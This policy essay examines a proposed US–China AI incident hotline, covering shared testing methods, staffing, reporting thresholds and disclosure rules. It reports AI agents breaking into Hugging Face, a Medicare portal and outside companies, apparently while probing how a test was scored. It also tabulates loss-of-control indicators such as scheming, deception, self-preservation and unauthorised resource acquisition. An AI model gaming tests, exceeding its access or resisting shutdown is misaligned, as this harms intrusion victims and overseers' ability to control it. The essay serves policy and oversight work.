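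### Comparing tests without sharing the answers

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment want the dialogue to do more than carry alerts. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The talks would help each side do this better and show it what the other was doing. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the approach doesn't depend on them.

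Sheehan starts from the fact that nobody in Silicon Valley or Shanghai knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. If both countries are bad at this, a promise to do it together is worth less than each getting better at it separately. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the safety of Chinese systems matters to the United States because AI's risks cross borders.

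The obvious subject for talks beyond a hotline is testing for extreme risks, such as a model that can help design a new pathogen or evade its operators' control. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares such tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardised, and that a model can change after its release. The difficulty is that a good test for a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions for building it. For example, questions that test whether a model understands how to make a pathogen more contagious also show a weapons-maker what they need to know.

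The two countries can get around this problem by sharing how they run a test while keeping its tasks and scores secret. Suppose an American laboratory wants to know whether its model would help an amateur do dangerous biology. It gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, sets both the same tasks, and has experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them. The laboratory could explain this method to Chinese researchers, including how many volunteers it took to get a clear result and what went wrong the first time. The Chinese researchers could then run the experiment on their own model with their own tasks.

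Singer would include methods for organising red teams (groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave) but exclude specialist biological knowledge and prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data. The other entries in the table extend this reasoning.

| Part of a test | Share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How to organise a red team | Yes | It helps find faults in any model |
| How to measure what a model adds to an amateur's ability | Yes | Each side can supply its own tasks |
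| The tasks and correct answers in biology | No | They could help someone make a weapon |
| Prompts that extract sensitive data | No | They may work on models already in public use |
| A model's scores | Perhaps in broad terms | Exact scores reveal a country's lead and its weak points |

For some methods, it will be hard to decide whether to share them. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would need advice from the companies that build the models. Singer recommends involving the companies while remembering that they have their own interests.

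A developer who knows how a test works can train a model to pass it. That would be a serious problem if a treaty relied on the results. It matters less when each country tests its own models for its own protection, because a developer who cheats mostly misleads its own government.

Some evidence suggests that the idea is practical. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. This suggests that the two research communities already have enough in common to exchange findings, though it also shows that Chinese researchers made considerable progress without an official dialogue. Sheehan notes that over four years China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, and thinks American officials could also learn from how it works without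 copying its censorship.

The exchange would also help officials judge each other's claims. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But the Americans can ask follow-up questions, which the Chinese officials will struggle to answer if their country has not run the tests. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, rather than trust in its intentions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise told China Daily (2026) that reducing shared risks does not require broad trust or any compromise on national interests.

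The precedents for going beyond a hotline are weaker than supporters suggest. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) cites American and Soviet laboratories that worked together on reactor safety and securing nuclear material while their governments remained rivals. But much of the work on nuclear material took place in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and when Russia badly needed American money. China in 2026 is in a much stronger position and has less reason to give foreign experts access.

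Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for talks by their value and chances of success. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of success, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and threats from non-state actors ranked near the top. The panel was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the ranking is only suggestive. The gap between the groups is easier to believe, because the more pessimistic group had experience negotiating with Beijing.

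### Chips, copied models and changes of government

The two countries are trying to hold these talks during a dispute over the same technology. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. He added that China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own chips.

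Loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, so Chinese negotiators will be tempted to offer cooperation on safety in exchange. Singer and Sheehan both reject this bargain. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort by people who want to do it, and that a half-hearted programme adopted as a concession would not work. If Chinese officials want only to trade, Sheehan would walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, along with open-source policy and access to American models. That may be hard to sustain because Bessent leads for the United States on both trade and AI.

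Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, causes a different problem. By July, American politicians and several major US AI companies, including Anthropic, had accused Chinese developers of using it illicitly to extract American technology. Beijing called the claim "groundless", according to the Associated Press. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

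This dispute limits what the dialogue can do. Distillation and thorough testing both require large numbers of a model's answers, so an American company that suspects Chinese laboratories of copying its models will not let Chinese researchers put thousands of questions to those models to test their safety. Joint testing would face this problem, but comparing methods avoids it because each side tests only its own models.

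According to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese officials now accept that the risks are real but still need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. Bessent has made this harder by saying that the talks depend on American superiority, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

Beijing may also doubt that an American promise would last. An anonymous reader of Geopolitechs argued that China should not lock itself into agreements that the Americans cannot guarantee will survive a change of leadership. One reader's comment is very weak evidence of what Beijing thinks, but the worry is reasonable, since the Geneva dialogue met only once and ended with the Biden administration. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump told Xi in Shenzhen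 that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant it warmly, but an official in Beijing could well ask what happens afterwards. Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

These doubts are a reason to prefer small commitments. China risks little by receiving a warning or describing a testing method, even if the next American president ends the talks. It would risk much more by slowing its own developers in exchange for an American promise that might last only two years.

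### A first step or a substitute

Most people in this debate would accept a next meeting where officials set up the alert channel, compare some testing methods and agree to meet again, but they disagree about where that leads.

According to PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation, and expect regular contact to build more trust than formal agreements would. Kimmel sees information-sharing as a foundation for more ambitious arrangements later, while R Street would be content with information-sharing alone. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went much further, urging the two governments to use the September talks to discuss the speed of AI development itself. That month, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could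 all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The hotline is a bilateral version of that alert system, so the US and China have started with his last step.

The two governments could settle for a modest channel instead of stronger measures because it is easy to announce. Kimmel lists several reasons why either government might want to talk without acting, including the need for something positive in a summit document, the wish to look responsible, and the hope of stalling binding rules. The September summit fits this description closely. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and a day later the White House announced a hotline that required no company in either country to change anything.

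But a hotline can only displace stronger measures that were otherwise achievable. In 2026 neither government was ready to sign limits on frontier models, so agreeing to set up a hotline probably didn't prevent a stronger agreement. The risk of that would grow after a serious accident, when the public in both countries might demand much more and officials could point to the hotline as proof that they had already acted.

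Earlier channels give some support to both views. The Moscow–Washington hotline of June 1963 came only a few weeks before a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came a year before the first limits on the two countries' missiles. These modest channels did not prevent binding agreements, but they probably did not cause them either, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments into wanting more. The US–China maritime talks are more discouraging. Officers have met since 1998, with interruptions, and are still discussing safe behaviour at sea, so the talks offer no evidence that regular meetings lead to restraint by themselves.

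Sheehan's position holds up best against this evidence, because it does not depend on the talks expanding. If American and Chinese laboratories catch more of their models' dangerous abilities before release, the dialogue will have been worthwhile even if the governments never sign anything. Sheehan admits that this might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. The need for speed is the weak point, since they took more than two years after the Geneva meeting to agree to set up a telephone line or its equivalent.

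## Who would answer, and what would have to be reported

Whatever the dialogue leads to, the alert channel will be useful only if each government puts someone on duty, tells that person which events to report, and makes sure the news arrives early enough to matter. By mid-November 2026, neither had said publicly how it would do any of this.

### Trade officials, diplomats, soldiers or engineers

The trade teams have an obvious claim to run the line because they negotiated it. Xinhua reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined Bessent at the New York talks. China's Commerce Ministry later said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Ministry spokesperson He Yadong added that China would stay in close touch with the US on follow-up work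 under the same mechanism.

This arrangement has advantages for Beijing. Chinese officials are wary of discussing sensitive subjects with Americans unless their own leaders have approved the contact, and the trade mechanism already has that approval. It also puts a vice premier in charge, who has far better access to Xi than the head of a technical agency would.

The disadvantage is that the AI talks then depend on the trade talks. If Beijing cancelled a trade round over new chip restrictions, the AI talks would stop too unless somebody made an exception for them. The mechanism also does not suit the Americans' original proposal well, because they wanted alerts about threats to national security, and a Commerce Ministry official who received one would have to pass it to another ministry before anyone could act on it.

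The ministry's description may already be out of date, because He Yadong spoke before Beijing published the summit text. That text lists the AI dialogue as a separate result and doesn't name a ministry to run it. Beijing could leave the dialogue with the trade team and put the alert line somewhere else. That would be sensible, since a good negotiator is not necessarily the right person to interpret an urgent technical warning.

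The table compares the main candidates. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Who would run the line | Authority | Knowledge of AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance officials | High, with direct access to the leaders | Low, though the US Treasury knows how banks defend themselves | Good by appointment, doubtful at night |
| Foreign ministries | They speak for the government but must consult others first | Low | Someone is usually on duty, but sensitive replies take time |
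| Militaries | High over their own forces, very little over companies | Good on weapons | Good equipment, but a poor record of answering |
| Technical AI bodies | Low | High | Potentially fast, if they had a night shift and permission to write |

Asia Society finds that in both Washington and Beijing, the bodies that know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves. It lists nine American institutions, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency, and concludes that no single one is clearly responsible for risk diplomacy with other countries. Its Chinese list is about as long and includes the internet regulator, the police and the army.

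No candidate is good at everything, so the two governments could separate the job of receiving a message from that of understanding it. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a template. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up these centers in 1987. Their staff work day and night, exchanging short messages in a fixed format, mostly notifications that arms control agreements require. A duty officer can pass on these messages without knowing much about missiles.

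An AI desk could work the same way. The duty officer would acknowledge the message within minutes and wake a specialist at a technical body, who would explain it to an official with the power to act. MacCarthy and Schonander advise pairing senior officials with technical experts in the talks, and that makes at least as much sense for the duty roster.

The American centre is in the State Department and already has some experience with cyber incidents. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the link between their centres for serious ones. In the best-known message of this kind, sent on 31 October 2016, the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. That was a legitimate use of the link, but the message made an accusation rather than explaining an accident. A US–China line could easily end up being used for accusations too.

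Washington also has to connect the hotline to the system through which companies report incidents. In mid-October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Michael is the under secretary of war for research and engineering. If the companies' reports went to the Pentagon while the Treasury ran the hotline, each warning would have to pass through two departments before it left Washington.

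### What counts as an incident

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents deserve a warning or how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication and warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

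LaRoche is right about the gap, but how much it matters depends on who is using the line. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 had no list of reportable events either. The leaders used it when they judged a situation serious enough, and two presidents could do the same with AI. This wouldn't work for a duty officer, because an officer with no rule to follow will ask a superior, who may ask another. Agreed criteria would mainly let a junior officer send a warning without a debate.

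The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents is an example of such a rule. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it means a government must give notice even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The rest would be hard to copy for AI, which has no single event as easy to recognise as a nuclear detonation.

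Existing proposals give a duty officer little help in deciding which incidents to report. Cantwell's framework would use the channel for incidents that threaten either country's security, but the officer would have to judge which incidents do. Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the talks around three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, and systemic risks. These are reasonable headings for an agenda, but they sort incidents by type, and the officer needs to know how serious an incident is. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* includes a threshold based on computing power among the tools that countries could share. That could identify the models that need the most supervision, but a model below the threshold can still hack into a hospital's computer systems.

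The most detailed list of warning signs comes from the Institute for Security and Technology. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to spot an approaching threat. The paper distinguishes an indicator, a kind of behaviour that could signal a loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Steve Kelly and two colleagues took this method to China in April. The first two columns below summarise the seven indicators, and the third is a judgment about when a foreign government would need to hear about them.

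| Indicator | Behaviour | When another country would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey | Rarely, until it acts on them |
| Manipulation | It finds and exploits vulnerable people, including its operators | If those people are abroad |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Rarely, unless it has fooled officials about a crisis |
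| Self-preserving behaviour | It tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | If it copies itself to foreign computers |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions, data or human help without approval | If it breaks into foreign systems |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation | If it controls weapons or infrastructure |
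| Model and behaviour drift | It gradually becomes less reliable after release | Rarely, because ordinary talks are fast enough |

By February 2026, researchers had documented all seven in controlled experiments, academic research and systems people were using. A rule requiring every instance to be reported would therefore keep the line constantly busy.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a severity scale. At level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 consistent patterns across several systems. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, as well as single cases that combine three or more indicators. At level 5 control has broken down, corrections no longer work and the harm is large.

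The scale is better for following a trend than for deciding quickly whether to send a message. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The controlled test suggests level 1, but the break-in at a real company suggests a much higher level. Beijing would have cared about the break-in and hardly at all that it happened during a test.

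The two governments should agree on a threshold for warnings instead of leaving it to the sender, which might wait too long. Suppose that a timely warning would save the other country $500 million, and that a needless one would cost the sender $5 million in trouble and embarrassment. A sender that counted both countries' losses equally would send a warning once the chance of real danger reached 1%. But most governments care less about a rival's losses than about their own. A sender that gave the rival's losses a tenth of the weight would wait until the chance reached 10%, when the warning might be too late.

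If the threshold were so low that Washington sent a warning whenever the chance of danger was about 1%, roughly 99 in 100 warnings would be false alarms, and the people receiving them in Beijing would soon stop treating them as urgent. The obvious compromise is to have two kinds of message, a routine notice that someone can read in the morning and an urgent alert that wakes people up.

Public health probably offers the best working model for the reporting threshold. Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to disclose the SARS epidemic. Under the revised regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

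The questions in an AI version could be whether an event was serious, whether it was unexplained, whether it might have reached systems in the other country, and whether the other government might take it for an attack. Answering yes to the first two would have been enough to require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. A break-in at a foreign government's website would also have to be reported, even if it did little damage. Nobody would have to decide whether an AI system had "really" escaped control, and arguing about that could take up the first day after an incident.

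### The proposed risk and incident dialogue

Somebody would still have to negotiate those questions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a permanent body to do this, which Godek and Elmgren call the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Through it, the US and China would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, which would answer LaRoche's complaint fairly directly. They would also routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their domestic rules, write procedures for notifying each other of an incident, and review incidents afterwards.

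The two governments would appoint representatives to head a coordinating group, which would run the dialogue. Subgroups on particular subjects would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Physical accidents involving military AI, such as a stray drone, would go to existing defence channels, which the two countries would adapt. This would settle a question that the September texts leave open, if both militaries agreed to it.

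The most useful feature of the membership is that the subgroups include industry, because company engineers will often be the only people who understand what a model has done. They also have an interest in playing down an incident, so officials would need their own specialists to question them.

Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings and would introduce the structure in phases. Their main precedent is the military maritime agreement, which provides for an annual meeting, with working groups and special sessions when needed. That schedule is fine for discussing definitions but slow for reviewing an accident. The special session on the Hainan collision of April 2001 took place that September, and in five months an AI developer might well replace the model under discussion.

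One precedent for the dialogue's leadership is the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which brought senior US and Chinese officials together every year from 2009 to 2016. It had authority because the US secretaries of state and the Treasury led the American side. But its meetings were very large, and the first Trump administration replaced it within months of taking office. Any dialogue that depends on senior appointees could be replaced in the same way. The technical subgroups might survive a change of government more easily if permanent officials ran them.

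Washington and Beijing could spend years agreeing on definitions, and they have not moved quickly so far. In May, Bessent expected discussions on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks, according to an early version of Elmgren and Koh's proposal. The first official dialogue took place about four months later. That early version proposed a lightweight but formal mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Starting with that mechanism and a crude reporting threshold would be sensible, and the governments could improve the definitions after a few real messages.

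### Whether a government would know in time

A good threshold is useless if the government does not hear about the incident, and the cases that became public in 2026 give reason to doubt that it would.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models got into three outside companies | April onwards | Anthropic found the incidents in a review after the Hugging Face case |
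| An Anthropic model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website | May and August | Anthropic reported it to the government and made it public in October |
| An OpenAI model got into closed parts of an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government heard in September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face called the FBI |

The Medicare portal publishes statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model entered it during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called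 the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the AI channel had been working. In June the ministry might have noticed American servers visiting pages that outsiders should not have been able to open. Its security staff would probably have suspected American intelligence. If they had used the channel to ask, the American duty officer would have had nothing to tell them, because nobody in the US government would have needed to know about the exercise. The officer could have truthfully replied, "we are not aware of any such operation", but a guilty government would write the same thing. In September OpenAI would have come forward, and Washington could have sent an accurate alert three months late. The alert might still have been worth sending to clear up the suspicion, but it would have come too late to prevent any retaliation over the summer.

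At least some of those three months may have passed before OpenAI noticed. A legal reporting deadline helps only once a company knows it has something to report. Until then, the remedy is better monitoring inside the company.

The Hugging Face case moved faster because the victim noticed. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company. Washington could not have warned anyone during those days unless OpenAI had known what was happening and said so. When Hugging Face called the FBI, officials had a victim and could start looking for the culprit. A likely motive emerged only in August, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly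 to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Beijing had a legitimate interest in this case even though both companies were American. Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, so an intruder there could in principle tamper with files that Chinese companies and their customers rely on. As soon as the FBI heard about the break-in, Washington could usefully have told Beijing that it had happened, that the cause was unexplained, and that Chinese developers should check their files. Washington would not have had to admit anything about OpenAI, because officials might not yet have known it was involved.

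Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI case, other developers quickly found comparable incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's review, for example, found that an outside vendor had wrongly given Anthropic's models internet access, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

Sometimes there will be no company to report an incident. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run on an ordinary machine could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Their worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang conclude that governments need independent incident reporting that extends beyond the frontier companies.

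Al-Sayed sees this as the main limit of the nuclear model. The nuclear centres report what governments do with their own weapons, so the sender already has the facts. Frontier AI belongs to private companies, and some of the recent break-ins became known only because a company reported itself. Al-Sayed thinks a channel on the nuclear model would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. That goes a bit too far, because victims and security researchers also raise alarms, as Hugging Face did, but it fairly describes the Medicare case.

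These cases suggest that each side should be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to report its own. The victim is often the first to know that something is wrong, and the developer may be the only one who can say what it was. A Chinese bank or ministry that found an intruder could ask through the channel whether an American AI system was responsible, and the American desk could ask the few companies whose models were capable of it. This would require a list of company contacts who answer at night and a promise to send a first reply within, say, 12 hours, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

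### What companies have to report

American companies have few federal duties to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, September 2026) explains that no single federal law specifically targets the companies developing highly capable AI. In October, the White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, the task force was still discussing how developers and critical infrastructure operators should share information, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

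A demand from the White House still carries weight with companies that want government contracts and lenient rules. But nobody has specified what "immediately" means or what happens to a company that waits.

State laws are firmer but quite narrow. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is a threat to life. Its law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on other clauses, such as the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The law is meant to catch catastrophes, but hotline staff also need to know about events that merely look like hostile acts.

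Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. The bill would be a clear improvement because it would cover an event like the Medicare breach, but seven days is much too long to wait when an intrusion is still spreading. It would also send the reports to yet another department.

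Workers could sometimes reveal an incident that their company was hiding. In September New York's attorney general urged people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Such a report is unlikely to produce an alert within hours, because the attorney general's staff would first have to work out whether an anonymous complaint was true and whom to call in Washington.

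China has much shorter deadlines for ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. These rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network. A Chinese power company would have to report a break-in quickly, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report that its model had broken into an American power company.

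China's measures for AI developers in particular are less strict. China Daily describes voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and a 2025 national safety framework that gives guidance on sorting and countering risks. So although the two countries' systems differ a great deal, each government will often learn sooner about AI incidents that harm its own country than about those that start there. This is another reason to let each side ask questions.

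### Whether a government would tell

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is the best evidence on candour. American officers discovered the error in the spring, but the public heard of it only in September. Neither government has said that Washington told Beijing privately in the months between.

The Chinese coverage shows why officials keep such mistakes quiet. Two days after CNN's report, the state-run Global Times published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which used the episode to criticise the American military's enthusiasm for AI. One Chinese expert told Feng that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before checking. The criticism was reasonable, and the article also called for cooperation on AI safety, but an American official deciding whether to report the next mistake would still remember the coverage.

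Companies have their own reasons to stay silent, including the risk that a prompt and detailed report to the government becomes evidence in a lawsuit. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Congress could protect the contents of early warnings from use in court, as American law already does for some voluntary safety reports in aviation. Critics would object, with some justice, that this lets careless companies off lightly.

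On the Chinese side, an official may fear punishment for the accident more than for hiding it. The health regulations require governments to report outbreaks, but when a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan, the World Health Organization learned of it on 31 December 2019 from a notice by the city's health commission, not from Beijing. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the rules allow for a first reply. That China did answer is another argument for a right to ask, and it suggests that Beijing finds it easier to respond to a specific question than to volunteer bad news.

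Nobody can compel either government to be honest. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanism and says it is better understood as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. The only penalty for abusing the channel is that the other side stops believing what comes through it. That may deter a trivial lie, but a government might accept the penalty to conceal a major operation.

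### How the recipient could check an alert

A government that receives an alert has to establish whether the message is authentic and whether it is true. Authenticity is easier to establish, but impostors can get through. In November 2022, on the night a missile killed two people in eastern Poland, a Russian prankster reached President Andrzej Duda by pretending to be the French president. An AI system that can imitate voices would make such a trick easier. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a workshop whose participants stressed the need for cryptographic authentication at every stage of a crisis message. The two sides can exchange secret keys in advance, so that only the right office can produce a valid message. This rules out impostors but doesn't show whether what the office says is true.

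How well officials can check the contents of an alert depends on how much time they have. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning by American and Chinese experts that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In that time, officials could confirm who sent the message but do little else. The experts' other proposals, which according to The Jerusalem Post include putting nuclear systems off limits, are therefore more promising for that scenario than any method of checking an alert.

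Given a few hours, the recipient can compare the message with its own evidence. If Washington says that a runaway American system has been using certain servers since Tuesday, Chinese engineers can check whether the intrusions in their banks came from those servers and began around then. A deliberate attacker could also supply accurate details, but it would have to reveal its own servers, and an attacker who wants to continue will be reluctant to help the victim block the attack. An alert is therefore most convincing when it contains details that help the victim defend itself, but such an alert is also the hardest to get approved by the sender's security agencies.

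The opposite abuse is an alert that exaggerates. A government could invent a danger to make the other side disconnect something important, or report a rival company's model to damage its reputation. The recipient can limit the harm by starting with precautions that are easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring, and waiting for evidence before it shuts anything down. A fixed form would help. The sender could use it to state when they discovered the incident, whether the system is still active, and how confident they are, with "unexplained" as an acceptable answer. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on such short messages would also force both governments to think through their own procedures.

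An outside investigator can help over several months. METR's independence makes its findings on the Hugging Face attack more credible than OpenAI's own account would have been. Beijing would trust an American organisation less than Washington does, so a joint review might need one investigator from each country, each looking only at material the developer had agreed to show. Such a review would fit the fourth job Godek and Elmgren give their dialogue, which is reviewing incidents afterwards.

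Such a review depends on records that nobody has altered, and cryptography offers a partial solution. The sender could include with its first alert a digital fingerprint of the relevant computer logs, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the logs. The fingerprint would not reveal what the logs contain. Months later the sender could show some or all of the logs to the reviewers, who would calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two. A government could still doctor the logs before sending the fingerprint, but it would have to do so in the first few hours, before it knew what the other side had seen.
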